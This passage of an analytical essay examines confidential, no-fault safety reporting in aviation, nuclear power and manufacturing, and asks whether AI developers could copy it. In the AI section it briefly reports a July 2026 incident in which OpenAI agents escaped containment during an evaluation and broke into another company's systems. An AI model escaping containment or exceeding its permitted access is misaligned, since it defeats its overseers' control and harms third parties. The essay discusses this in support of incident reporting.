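Confidentiality removes a risk of reporting, because writing to NASA does not make the FAA any more likely to find out. The waiver also adds a benefit, much like insurance. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude, a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000, and there is a 30% chance that the FAA will learn of the deviation from another source. Filing is then worth $6,000. If better radar software raises that chance to 90%, filing is worth $18,000.

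Reports can therefore rise because the regulator is watching more closely, even if pilots make no more mistakes. In *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987), Michal Tamuz found that pilots sent more reports to NASA after the FAA introduced software that automatically detected aircraft flying too close together. They had more reason to want the waiver once a computer was likely to catch them.

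Protection from punishment isn't the only reason people report. AOPA, the association of American aircraft owners and pilots, says that about 42% of reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) don't involve rule-breaking. The penalty waiver could still matter for the other 58% or so.

Two early schemes suggest that people want both a waiver of discipline and a recipient they trust. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA ran a scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft. It withdrew immunity after about a year, and reports fell so far that it abandoned the scheme. Eisenbraun took this account, which includes no counts, from aviation groups that were lobbying to keep immunity. The FAA's 1975 programme offered to waive discipline but still failed, so the offer was not enough when it came from the FAA alone. The same aviation groups said that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over,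 which is hard to reconcile with a starting point of zero. Pilots' and controllers' organisations also promised at that time to recommend the system to their members, which may have mattered as much as NASA's involvement.

### Does immunity shelter the careless?

Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, thought so. In 1979 Bond proposed to abolish the waiver and keep only the confidentiality. The waiver was more generous then, because one report protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who had filed nothing. Bond complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. (For anyone who wants to hear about near misses, this is rather good advice.)

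In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and Bond said that the waiver had blocked another 116, about a quarter of the combined total. Bond also argued that removing the waiver would lose little information, because observers or third parties had filed six in ten of the reports about human error.

Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, looked into the blocked cases. In 28% of them, the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. Another 40% involved faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. This leaves about 37 cases in two years in which the waiver alone might have spared someone punishment.

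The FAA and the system's advisers reached a compromise. The waiver now protects only the person who files, and the FAA still completes its investigation. A recorded violation removes the protection for the next five years, so a pilot the FAA keeps catching can't keep using it. This seems a good answer to Bond's worry, although it does nothing about a careless pilot nobody else reports.

The reporting system survived the narrower waiver. It had received a little over 5,000 reports a year before the change, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) put the annual figure at 32,000 by 1997. But Eisenbraun predicted that the change itself would inflate the count, because a captain and first officer who had once been protected by a single form would now each need to file one.

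### More reports, but no more alerts

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says the system has received more than 2.3 million reports. It also gives monthly figures, which can be compared with those from the first quarter.

| Period | Reports per month | Alerts per month | Reports per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter, 1976 | 488 | 43 | 11 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 | 36 | 246 |

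Reports have risen eighteenfold, while NASA sends out slightly fewer alerts. NASA may have dealt with the most obvious hazards early on, or it may now set a higher standard for an alert. Staffing could also limit the number of alerts, since AOPA reports that the system's funding had stayed flat since 1997 while reports kept reaching record numbers. When reports passed 100,000 in 2023, NASA called this a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. People may well have become more willing to report, but the number of alerts doesn't show that NASA learns of eighteen times as many serious hazards.

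Very little of the growth has come from air traffic controllers. In the late 1970s, controllers filed 44.5% of the reports, or roughly 185 a month. In March 1996 they filed 83 out of 2,568, according to NASA's *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons* (1996). In February 2026 they filed 266, still only 3% of the total. Controllers now have their own protected programme, which may receive some of their reports, but it began in 2008 and so can't explain the earlier fall. The narrower waiver may have discouraged controllers from reporting, and so may President Reagan's dismissal of more than 11,000 of them for striking in 1981.

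### Programmes run by airlines

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), under an agreement with the FAA and usually a union. A pilot reports to the airline, and a committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA decides whether the report qualifies for protection and what should happen next, such as extra training. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA limits any penalty and the airline normally agrees not to discipline the pilot. The ASRS waiver covers only FAA penalties.

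The committee can interview the pilot and fix a problem at that airline, which NASA can't easily do once it has returned the identity strip. But NASA points out that people may be less forthcoming with their own company, and that the company may suppress information that makes it look bad or exposes it to lawsuits. A warning may also stay inside one airline, as United's did in 1974. NASA is describing the weaknesses of an alternative to its own system, though it adds that most ASAPs support sharing their data with it.

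These programmes also depend on good relations between the union and management. Between about 2006 and 2008, the pilots' programmes at Delta, Comair and American Airlines lapsed during disputes, largely about how the companies used reports in discipline. Pilots lost the programmes' protection but could still report to NASA. Comparing their reports to NASA before and after the suspensions would show whether the information was lost or just went elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, so the suspensions mainly show that a dispute can easily close a reporting channel.

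### Denmark's 2001 law

In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on national television that controllers kept quiet about their mistakes because they feared punishment for losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. The Danish parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001.

SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes a law that protects controllers and pilots from prosecution and discipline if they report an incident within 72 hours, unless the incident involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law promises confidentiality, and anyone who breaks that promise commits an offence. But the law makes reporting compulsory, and people who fail to report can be fined.

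Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at the Danish air traffic control provider Naviair, described the results in 2003. Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) gives the counts for air traffic control:

| | Year before | First year of the new system |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 15 | 980 |
| Losses of separation | 15 | 40–50 |

Reports of losses of separation, which made up all 15 of the earlier reports, about tripled. The 65-fold rise in the total is misleading because about 930 of the later reports came from a new list of reportable events that included equipment failures and small departures from procedure. Tripling is still a large change, and it probably doesn't reflect more danger, since European air traffic fell after the attacks of September 2001.

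Immunity's share of the rise in reports is harder to determine because Denmark introduced immunity, confidentiality and the duty to report on the same day. Naviair also briefed its controllers extensively, set up a new investigation department and told people what came of their reports. Any of these measures could have increased reporting.

The law also gives people a reason to report before someone else does. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only if they report it too, so a controller who knows the pilot noticed would be foolish to stay silent. As with the American waiver, some of the new reports may come from people who expected to be caught.

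Pilots' reports rose by less. Denmark's ICAO paper, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), puts the increase at more than 75%. Pilots already filed reports under the old system, although it did not protect them from prosecution or keep their reports from the press.

Counts in other countries also depend on what staff think is worth reporting. Belgium's air traffic control provider, skeyes, received 2,029 reports in 2025, 20 times as many as 15 years earlier. It attributes the increase to its safety culture, but also says that staff now report every safety event, "no matter how trivial".

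### Did flying become safer?

Some reports led to fixes. In the 1970s, a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night received permission to descend to 3,500 feet and had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. The pilot's report was the second of its kind to reach NASA, which told the FAA, and the FAA changed its procedures. In Denmark, the new reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft might have strayed onto a runway in use, and the authorities took action.

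Nobody can count the crashes that such changes prevented, as NASA acknowledges. Fatal accidents are also too rare in a country the size of Denmark for a few years of data to show an effect. Aviation has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment improved over the same period.

Voluntary reports can't fill this gap because they don't measure how common a hazard is. NASA warns that they are not a representative sample. ACSF (2026), a review of an ASAP for business aviation, found that altitude errors and close encounters with other aircraft made up about 32% of reports in each of three years. It concludes that such data can show where risk is concentrated but not yet how much it has changed.

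The January 2025 mid-air collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington, which killed 67 people, showed that a regulator can have many reports and still miss a danger. National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that several reporting systems had recorded thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners. The Washington Examiner reports that the FAA mostly reviewed these one at a time to check whether someone had broken a rule, and missed the pattern. Staff also feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. According to FedScoop, the board said in its final report that the FAA's air traffic organisation had "multiple opportunities" to identify the risk.

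In the model of the reporter's choice, protection lowers q, the chance of retaliation, but does not raise p, the chance that the report changes something. The Washington case suggests that p can be low even in the industry with the most experience of collecting reports. It also shows that a national promise of protection may not influence the people who write the rotas in a particular control tower.

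### Can prosecutors use the reports?

NASA protects reporters mainly by returning the identity strip, which leaves it with no names to hand over if a prosecutor demands the file. The FAA's 2021 circular says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. Airlines are less able to protect reporters, since they usually know who filed each report.

Denmark relies on law instead. Its investigators know the reporters' names but must keep the reports secret, and the public can't obtain the reports under the freedom of information act. Knowing the names lets investigators interview the people involved, but a later parliament could weaken the secrecy rules.

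Neither country protects people in the cases prosecutors would care about most. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached, and Danish immunity doesn't cover accidents or gross negligence. The rise in reporting is therefore evidence about near misses and minor violations, but weak evidence of whether people would be candid after a death.

### Where just culture draws the line

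A mechanic near the end of a double shift might forget to refasten a panel on an aircraft. Forgetting the panel would be an honest mistake, but working while exhausted may have been a choice. An organisation with a just culture has to decide which of these to judge.

The *Roadmap* describes two tests devised by the psychologist James Reason. The foresight test is whether the person knowingly did something that an average worker would recognise as making a serious error more likely. One of its examples is becoming excessively tired on a double shift, so the mechanic may be at fault. The substitution test is whether another competent and well-motivated mechanic could have made the same error in the same circumstances. If so, the mechanic is probably blameless.

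The answer depends on why the mechanic worked a double shift. If a supervisor asked the mechanic to stay because nobody else was available, most colleagues would probably say that they could have made the same mistake. They might be less forgiving if the mechanic had ignored an instruction to rest in order to earn well-paid overtime. In both cases the mechanic left the same panel unfastened, and a report of it would be equally valuable.

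Reason estimates that organisations judge only about 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events as deserving blame. This should reassure someone who made a simple slip, but whether the mechanic deserves blame is less clear, so the mechanic faces worse odds than average. Even a 10% chance of losing a career worth $500,000 is an expected loss of $50,000, far more than most people would pay to report a loose panel.

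Whether the mechanic is protected also depends on luck. The *Roadmap* argues against punishing people according to how much harm they caused, because they can't control that. Yet if the panel fell off and caused an accident, the FAA's waiver would no longer apply, even though the mechanic had done nothing different. There are good reasons to treat accidents separately, since the public expects a full investigation, but the exception makes the promise of protection less predictable.

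An organisation can make the judgement easier to predict by agreeing on examples with its staff in advance and by having a panel that includes people who do the same job. In Denmark, most of the investigators still work as controllers, which adds to their credibility, according to SKYbrary. Danish employers can also retrain a controller or remove them from duty for safety reasons, as long as they don't intend it as punishment, though a controller who loses their job this way may still see it as one.

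### Could AI companies copy aviation?

Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault incident reporting for AI, modelled on ASRS, so that safety information reaches people who can analyse it instead of staying with the team that produced it. They also mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into another company's systems. If staff at a rival developer had seen a smaller escape a few weeks earlier and told only their own managers, OpenAI would not have received the warning, just as TWA did not in 1974.

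The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, but unlike ASRS, it is compiled mainly from news stories by volunteers and editors. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analyse its 962 incidents and accept earlier criticism that media reports contain too little technical detail for developers to avoid repeating a mistake. In 2023 the database began recording official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of incidents added since then have one. It offers insiders no confidentiality or immunity, so its problems are not evidence that a confidential system would fail.

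A confidential system would need a recipient that AI staff trust, and the AI industry has no obvious equivalent of NASA. The recipient would have to understand frontier models without building them, and have no power to punish the people who report. A regulator that can block a model's release would face the same problem the FAA had in 1975. A government research institute or an independent charity might do better, if companies allowed their staff to talk to it.

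The waiver is even harder to copy. It is valuable to pilots because the FAA can suspend their licences. AI engineers don't need a licence, and mostly fear what their employer will do. A regulator could waive a company's fine for promptly reporting an incident, but that would benefit the company, not the engineer. The closest substitute is probably an agreement like an ASAP, in which the company promises not to discipline people for honest mistakes. Laws against retaliation now cover some AI staff, but they help people who report wrongdoing and don't necessarily protect an engineer who reports their own error.

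AI reports would also contain trade secrets. An engineer may be unable to explain a failure without describing an unreleased model or how the company trained it, whereas a pilot can describe a confusing approach to Las Vegas without revealing anything about their airline's business. To win the industry's support in 1976, the FAA agreed to leave airlines' names and aircraft models out of the ASRS database. Removing company names would protect AI developers much less, because there are only a handful at the frontier and their staff could often guess which one a report described. If only six people had worked on the test, the employer might also recognise which engineer wrote the report.

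The recipient could remove more detail, but that might leave out what other developers need to know. It could instead send the full warning privately to a few safety staff at each company and publish only a vague summary later. Companies would then have to trust one another's staff not to misuse the information. Airlines rarely need that kind of trust to share a warning about a mountain.

AI staff also lack the organisations that helped ASRS succeed. Pilots' and controllers' groups negotiated changes to the system before recommending it to their members, and unions usually have a seat on ASAP committees. Few AI researchers belong to a union, so a company that set up a similar committee today would probably have to choose the employees' representative itself or let the staff elect one.

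## Can a safety culture be built, and does it improve reporting?

Workers judge how much safety matters largely from what their supervisors say and do. Even when a company promises not to punish honest mistakes, its supervisors may talk only about deadlines. Most attempts to build a safety culture therefore start with supervisors. There have been few proper tests of these attempts. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, cite eight studies of attempts to improve safety climate and note that these attempts mainly tried to change how supervisors deal with their staff.

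### Telling supervisors what their workers hear

Dov Zohar of the Technion in Israel led three of the eight studies. Their premise is that working safely takes time and effort now, while the benefit is avoiding an injury that probably wouldn't have happened anyway. Workers therefore learn from experience to skip precautions. A supervisor who notices and comments on safe work gives them an immediate reason to work safely.

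In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, Zohar (2002) gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety, based on interviews with their workers. The supervisors' managers saw the same figures and told the supervisors that safety was a priority. In the 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback, the share of conversations touching on safety rose from 9% to about 58%, minor injuries fell and earplug use improved. The 18 comparison groups did not change.

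The fall in minor injuries is hard to interpret because workers can easily leave a bruise or sprain unreported, and may have a reason to do so once their boss starts asking about safety. Earplug use is better evidence because an observer can see it directly.

Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, tried a similar method at three more plants. Workers filled in a short form about their latest dealings with their supervisor, and observers walked through each plant counting unsafe acts. Supervisors got feedback every two weeks for three months, and the researchers kept observing for another four.

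| Site | Conversations touching on safety, before | By the end of follow-up | Unsafe acts by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refinery, refining section | 35% | 70% | near zero |
| Oil refinery, canning section | 25% | 65% | near zero |
| Pasta and baked goods plant | 54% | 68% | near zero |
| Dairy plant | 15% | nearly 50% | nearly 30% |

The dairy plant's most persistent problem was workers jamming doors open, which they still did about 40% of the time at the end of the study. The doors were supposed to stay shut, but forklift drivers then had to stop twice at each one. A supervisor's attention seems to work best on rules that take little effort to follow.

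None of these three plants had a comparison group, and workers may behave better when observers regularly walk past. But safety conversations at the refinery and the dairy kept increasing after the feedback stopped. Zohar and Luria take this as a sign that senior managers had made safety part of the supervisor's job.

The strongest test is Zohar and Polachek (2014), *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, which randomly divided the 26 supervisors of a heavy manufacturing plant into two groups of 13. One supervisor who was about to retire refused to take part, so the researchers swapped that team with another. Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked how much the supervisor had seemed to care about safety, speed and teamwork when they last spoke. Supervisors in one group then saw their scores at two meetings,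 six weeks apart, and chose their own targets. Each meeting lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and the people running them had about an hour's training.

| Measure | Teams whose supervisors got feedback | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 |
| Workers' rating of their own safe behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 to 3.20 | 2.75 to 2.93 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 to 2.37 | 2.73 to 2.64 |
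| Safety audit (1–10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 |

The audit is the most convincing result, because the two outside consultants who carried it out didn't know which teams were which. The feedback teams gained 1.92 points more than the others, a lot for two short meetings. (The paper isn't flawless. It gives average scores of about 0.8 for teamwork messages on a scale that starts at 1, so there is a mistake somewhere.)

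Workers in the feedback teams also reported that their supervisors had become much less insistent on speed, with the average workload score falling from 2.27 to 1.41 on a three-point scale. The supervisors had eased off on deadlines as well as adding safety reminders, and some of the gain in safety may have come from the reduced pressure. Zohar and Polachek did not measure output, so the study can't show what this cost the company.

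None of the three studies counted reports of errors or near misses. The closest measure is Zohar and Polachek's teamwork scale, which included whether colleagues kept each other informed. Scores on it rose from 2.92 to 3.44 in the feedback teams, but a worker who tells a colleague about a change of schedule may still not tell the boss about a dropped load. These experiments are good evidence that supervisors can improve compliance within a few months, but they provide very little evidence about candour.

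### Six weeks of one-to-one meetings

*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) came closer to measuring candour. The trial took place in autumn 2021 at Sandoz, then the generic-drugs division of Novartis. The fullest account, in *Managing Culture* (Fernández Castro, 2025), covers 544 teams with 4,349 employees.

The researchers randomly assigned teams to three groups. Managers in two groups received emails encouraging regular one-to-one meetings, with a one-page guide to running them. One version of the guide told managers to ask about each person's needs and aspirations. The other told them to ask about obstacles to the person's work and help remove them. Managers in the control group learned only that a study of meetings was under way.

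Before and after the six weeks, people answered company survey questions about whether they felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues and whether their team valued different perspectives. The guide about personal needs raised the average score by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, from about 83. The guide about obstacles raised it by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance.

Teams that began with the lowest scores gained about 4.9 points from the guide about personal needs, while teams in the middle gained 2.9 points from the guide about obstacles. Teams near the top of the scale had little room to improve. Perhaps people need to feel that their manager cares about them before they will say what is wrong with their work, but the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

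The surveys also asked employees whether, in the company as a whole, "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences". Neither guide had a detectable effect on the answers. This is probably the more important question for risk reporting. A scientist who thinks a drug trial has gone wrong may be comfortable telling the other seven people in the team, but has to warn someone who can stop the trial, and that person usually works outside the team.

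It is also unclear how long the gains lasted. Sandoz began sharing the findings with everybody in January 2022, which ended any comparison with the control group, and a few months later Novartis announced that it would spin Sandoz off. Zohar and Polachek had planned to return to their plant after a year but had to cancel when it changed owners. Casual conversations suggested to them that the effect had persisted for at least some people. The longest measured follow-up in any of these studies is therefore the four months at the refinery and the two food plants.

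Hospitals have tried many more schemes, but evaluated them less carefully. *Promoting a Culture of Safety as a Patient Safety Strategy* (Weaver, Lubomski and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 33 studies of team training, visits to wards by executives and programmes that combined several measures. Twenty-nine of the studies reported some improvement in safety culture or patient outcomes. However, most simply compared a hospital before and after the scheme, and the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low. The share reporting improvement may also be inflated, because hospitals have less reason to write up schemes that failed.

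O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) searched for attempts to improve psychological safety and speaking up in health care and found 14, with mixed results. Few of the studies objectively measured whether people spoke up more, and the reviewers doubted that teaching alone could change such deeply rooted behaviour. This is what one would expect from Detert and Edmondson's work on beliefs about speaking up. A nurse who has believed since childhood that one shouldn't embarrass the boss is unlikely to lose that belief after one workshop, particularly if the boss doesn't take part.

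### Nuclear power's rules on speaking up

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further than any of these schemes by expecting companies to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", where people feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. This expectation is a policy and not a binding rule.

The binding rule is a ban on retaliation. If a company or its contractor dismisses or demotes someone for raising a safety concern, the NRC can fine the company or act against its licence. The NRC can't get the worker's job back, so the worker has to complain to the Department of Labor for that.

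A ban on retaliation works only if someone can prove that retaliation happened, but a rumour can be enough to make control room staff afraid to speak. The NRC therefore also sends "chilling effect letters", in which it tells a company that its staff may be afraid to raise concerns and asks how the company plans to respond. In March 2016 it sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, after concluding that operators at the Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise concerns.

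In the model of the reporter's choice, a letter like this is meant to change employees' perception of q. It is hard to say how well it works. Because the letters are public, they show frightened staff that the regulator believes them, but they may also give other staff a reason to be afraid. The NRC sends the letters to plants that already have a problem, so a simple comparison with other plants can't show whether the letters help.

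#### Millstone

Northeast Utilities, which owned the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, is the standard example of a company that lost its workers' trust. In the early 1990s George Galatis, one of its engineers, objected that the plant was moving all of a reactor's fuel into a storage pool at once during refuelling, which its licence did not allow. Managers resisted for a long time, and Galatis eventually went to the NRC. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. The case also reflected badly on the NRC, because its staff had known about the practice for years.

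All three Millstone reactors were out of service by spring 1996. That October, the NRC ordered the company to hire an independent organisation to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. The reactors could not restart without the Commission's approval.

*Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis* (Carroll and Hatakenaka, 2001) describes how a nuclear business repaired its safety culture. Its new head, Bruce Kenyon, met staff regularly and told them to expect openness. Then in 1997 managers dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns. Kenyon had the case investigated quickly and reversed the decision, and senior executives began to review proposed disciplinary action before it took effect. Employees could now see that senior executives would check why a manager wanted to discipline them.

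One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never restarted. The improvement in safety culture seems to have been real, but few employers could copy it, because few have an outside body reporting on whether staff are afraid and a regulator that keeps the business shut until it finds those reports acceptable. It is hard to know how much Kenyon's meetings would have achieved without that pressure.

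#### Davis-Besse

Everyone at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio got used to what they saw, and this was a bigger problem than managers punishing people for speaking up. Cracked fittings on the reactor's lid were leaking water containing boric acid, and rust-coloured deposits had built up around them. Managers had repeatedly put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. In March 2002, workers found that the acid had eaten a large hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three eighths of an inch thick still held in the reactor's pressure at that spot.

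The NRC had been worried about this type of crack and wanted the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, but it agreed to wait until mid-February. Its inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner, FirstEnergy, the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision.

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years while FirstEnergy replaced managers and the reactor's lid. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 2004 but required outside experts to assess its safety culture every year for five years. The NRC also fined the company $5.45 million.

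Protection from retaliation would not have been enough here, because nobody treated the deposits as a reason to stop. People had photographed them, and many knew about the boric acid, so detection and willingness to report were both partly present.

### Do plants with better culture perform better?

*Exploring the Relationship Between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) tested whether plants with a better safety culture have fewer problems. It used a survey of nearly 3,000 employees at almost every American nuclear site, developed by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. It compared each site's answers with measures such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and the NRC's findings. Sites with better survey scores tended to do better on several measures in the same period, but the link with later performance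 was less consistent.

With only about 60 sites, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.51. It is also unclear what causes what. Employees may well rate a plant's culture poorly because it has just had emergency shutdowns. A richer owner could also afford both newer valves and a happier workforce.

Wider research has the same weakness. Zohar and Polachek cite meta-analyses in which safety climate predicted safety performance and injuries at least as well as any other known risk indicator, including unguarded physical hazards, but they also note that most research on climate only measures correlations. Even a reliable correlation of 0.3 would mean that two measures share only 9% of their variation (0.3 squared). Workers also often rate the climate and their own compliance on the same questionnaire, and someone in a good mood may rate both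 highly.

Fear can also distort the survey results. Suppose 40 of 100 employees are afraid to raise concerns, and half of those are also afraid to say so on a form. The survey shows that 20% are afraid. If management then convinces everyone that the form is anonymous, the figure doubles to 40%, although nobody has become more frightened. A company that pays managers for good survey scores would pay a manager less for persuading employees to answer honestly.

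An outsider could ask the questions instead. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors periodically assess frontier AI developers' safety culture and governance, and that these auditors should be able to interview staff. Davis-Besse's yearly assessments are a precedent. An outsider has less reason to want a flattering result, provided the company doesn't choose and pay the auditor.

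### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Boeing has tried nearly everything discussed so far: a reporting channel, promises of protection, a new bonus plan and a great deal of talk about culture. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), business pressure had led the company to suppress many safety activities around a new flight control system. Boeing told regulators that the system had worked well on a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about.

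Boeing launched a reporting channel called Speak Up in 2019. Congress then required an expert panel to examine the company's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of documents, interviewed over 250 people, and published its findings in February 2024. It found that what senior managers said about safety culture did not match what other employees experienced, and that many interviewees doubted the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

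Some Boeing employees inspect and approve aircraft on behalf of the FAA. Boeing had reorganised their unit so that managers had less chance to interfere with them, but the panel thought that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and about whom to lay off first. An inspector who knows who makes those decisions can feel pressure without being threatened.

On 5 January 2024, before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing said that Speak Up received more than six times as many reports in the early months of 2024 as in the same period of 2023. Some of that increase is probably greater willingness to report. But Boeing had also stopped production lines so that staff could discuss quality, and staff had seen pictures of the hole, so they must have been looking harder for defects as well. The formula for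 counting reports includes both detection and willingness, so the increase in the total can't be divided between them.

In the same year, Boeing changed the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft division so that safety and quality measures determined 60% of it. Financial results had previously determined 75%. The change removes some of the pressure to finish aircraft regardless of safety or quality, but whether it encourages reporting depends on the measures. If a quality score gets worse with every hour spent redoing faulty work, a mechanic who reports a badly drilled hole lowers everyone's bonus, much as the injured member of the ten-person crew did. Paying bonuses for completed inspections, as Hopkins and Maslen recommend, would avoid this.

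The results reported in 2025 were not very encouraging. In a company survey, 67% of employees said they were proud to work at Boeing, down from 91% in 2013, and only 27% would strongly recommend it as an employer. The survey followed a long strike and a plan to cut a tenth of the workforce, and pride is not a measure of willingness to report a fault. In September the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed an inspector to approve a 737 MAX that the inspector thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. This happened between September 2023 and February 2024, before most of the changes, so it is better evidence that the expert panel was right than that the reforms failed.

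### Is culture something managers can install?

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations think people can learn the habits that keep their organisations safe. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a sailor on an aircraft carrier who reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. Aircraft in the air had to divert to bases on land while the crew searched the deck. The next day, the sailor received a formal commendation.

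Weick and Sutcliffe call one of these habits a preoccupation with failure, which means treating small anomalies and near misses as information about the whole system. Kroll and colleagues list others: checking one another's work, respecting maintenance as much as new features, and investigating failures to fix the system instead of finding someone to blame. A team can also hold a "premortem", in which everyone imagines that a project has already failed and suggests why. This gives people with doubts a polite excuse to mention them.

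Researchers mostly found these habits by visiting organisations that were already safe, and some accident-prone organisations may have had the same habits. Commercial airlines and chip factories also lose customers when they interrupt operations, a problem the US Navy doesn't have when it diverts a squadron.

Susan Silbey, a sociologist at MIT, is much more sceptical. In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), Silbey notes that some people use "safety culture" to mean the attitudes of individual workers, while others mean something managers can design. Silbey thinks both are mistaken, because a culture emerges from everything that goes on in an organisation, including its conflicts, and no one can use it as a tool for preventing accidents. Studies that treat it as a tool also tend to examine the people with the least authority. Kroll and colleagues apply Silbey's warning to AI and compare the mistake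 to treating culture as an operating system that an engineer can install.

The experiments lend some support to Silbey's critics. Two short meetings with each supervisor raised an independent audit score by almost two points, and whatever the meetings changed, the change was deliberate. If "culture" means the ordinary habits of a work team, managers can evidently alter it with little effort.

But the same experiment illustrates Silbey's complaint about who gets studied. To compare teams fairly, Zohar and Polachek removed from the checklist every hazard that depended on senior management before the audits began. This was reasonable for an experiment on supervisors, but it meant that the audit could not have detected a danger like the one at Davis-Besse, where people well above supervisor level decided to put off the work on the lid. Similarly, the Sandoz trial improved how people felt about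 their teams but not how they felt about the company.

Others, including Stian Antonsen in *Safety Culture and the Issue of Power* (2009), argue that research on safety culture has paid too little attention to power. A manager who blames an accident on culture makes it sound as if everyone was responsible, when one person may have set the schedule and another may have refused to change it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose own stress test showed that rising interest rates could badly damage it. The bank's risk staff responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, and the losses led to a run that destroyed the bank. A campaign urging staff to speak up would not have addressed the problem, because the people who ran the test had already found the danger.

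This objection fits most of the cases well. Pressure to deliver aircraft was present throughout Boeing's troubles, and the cost of a shutdown influenced even the regulator at Davis-Besse. It also fits the supervisor experiments, where workers became safer at the same time as their supervisors stopped pushing them so hard. But culture may still matter, because power at the top can't easily explain why some of the wards Edmondson studied were much more open about mistakes than others in the same hospital.

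Kroll and colleagues doubt that a company can solve the problem by appointing an official critic. They cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group knew that the dissent was only a role. They think a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Engineers warned against launching *Challenger* in the cold, for example, but managers were not obliged to follow their advice.

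They find a more promising model in how large internet companies keep their services running. Engineers and managers agree in advance how much downtime is acceptable. A target of 99.9% availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once outages use up that time, the product team has to stop launching new features until the service is stable again. An engineer who then objects to a launch doesn't need to be brave or persuasive, because the company has already made the decision. Senior managers can still override it, but the process is deliberately awkward and they have to explain themselves afterwards.

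In the model of the reporter's choice, a rule like this raises p, the chance that a report changes something. It probably also lowers q, since nobody can blame the engineer for a limit that the executives signed. The rule wouldn't help with a warning about a risk that nobody had thought to set a limit for. Internet companies accept it largely because outages cost them money. When a failure would mostly hurt outsiders, Kroll and colleagues expect regulators will have to force the commitment, as the NRC did by keeping Millstone shut.

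## Do public ratings, praise and criticism change what companies do and disclose?

Putting pressure on a company through publicity costs much less than keeping its reactors shut. Outsiders can name the worst companies, honour the best or grade them all, and hope that managers care about their reputation. But companies decide how much to tell the people who judge them, so a rating can affect how much they disclose as well as how safely they work.

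### Naming the worst offenders

On 16 April 2009, the workplace safety agency OSHA issued $73,275 in penalties to a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia. Its press release suggested that safety was not part of the plant's culture, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day. The next month, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest.

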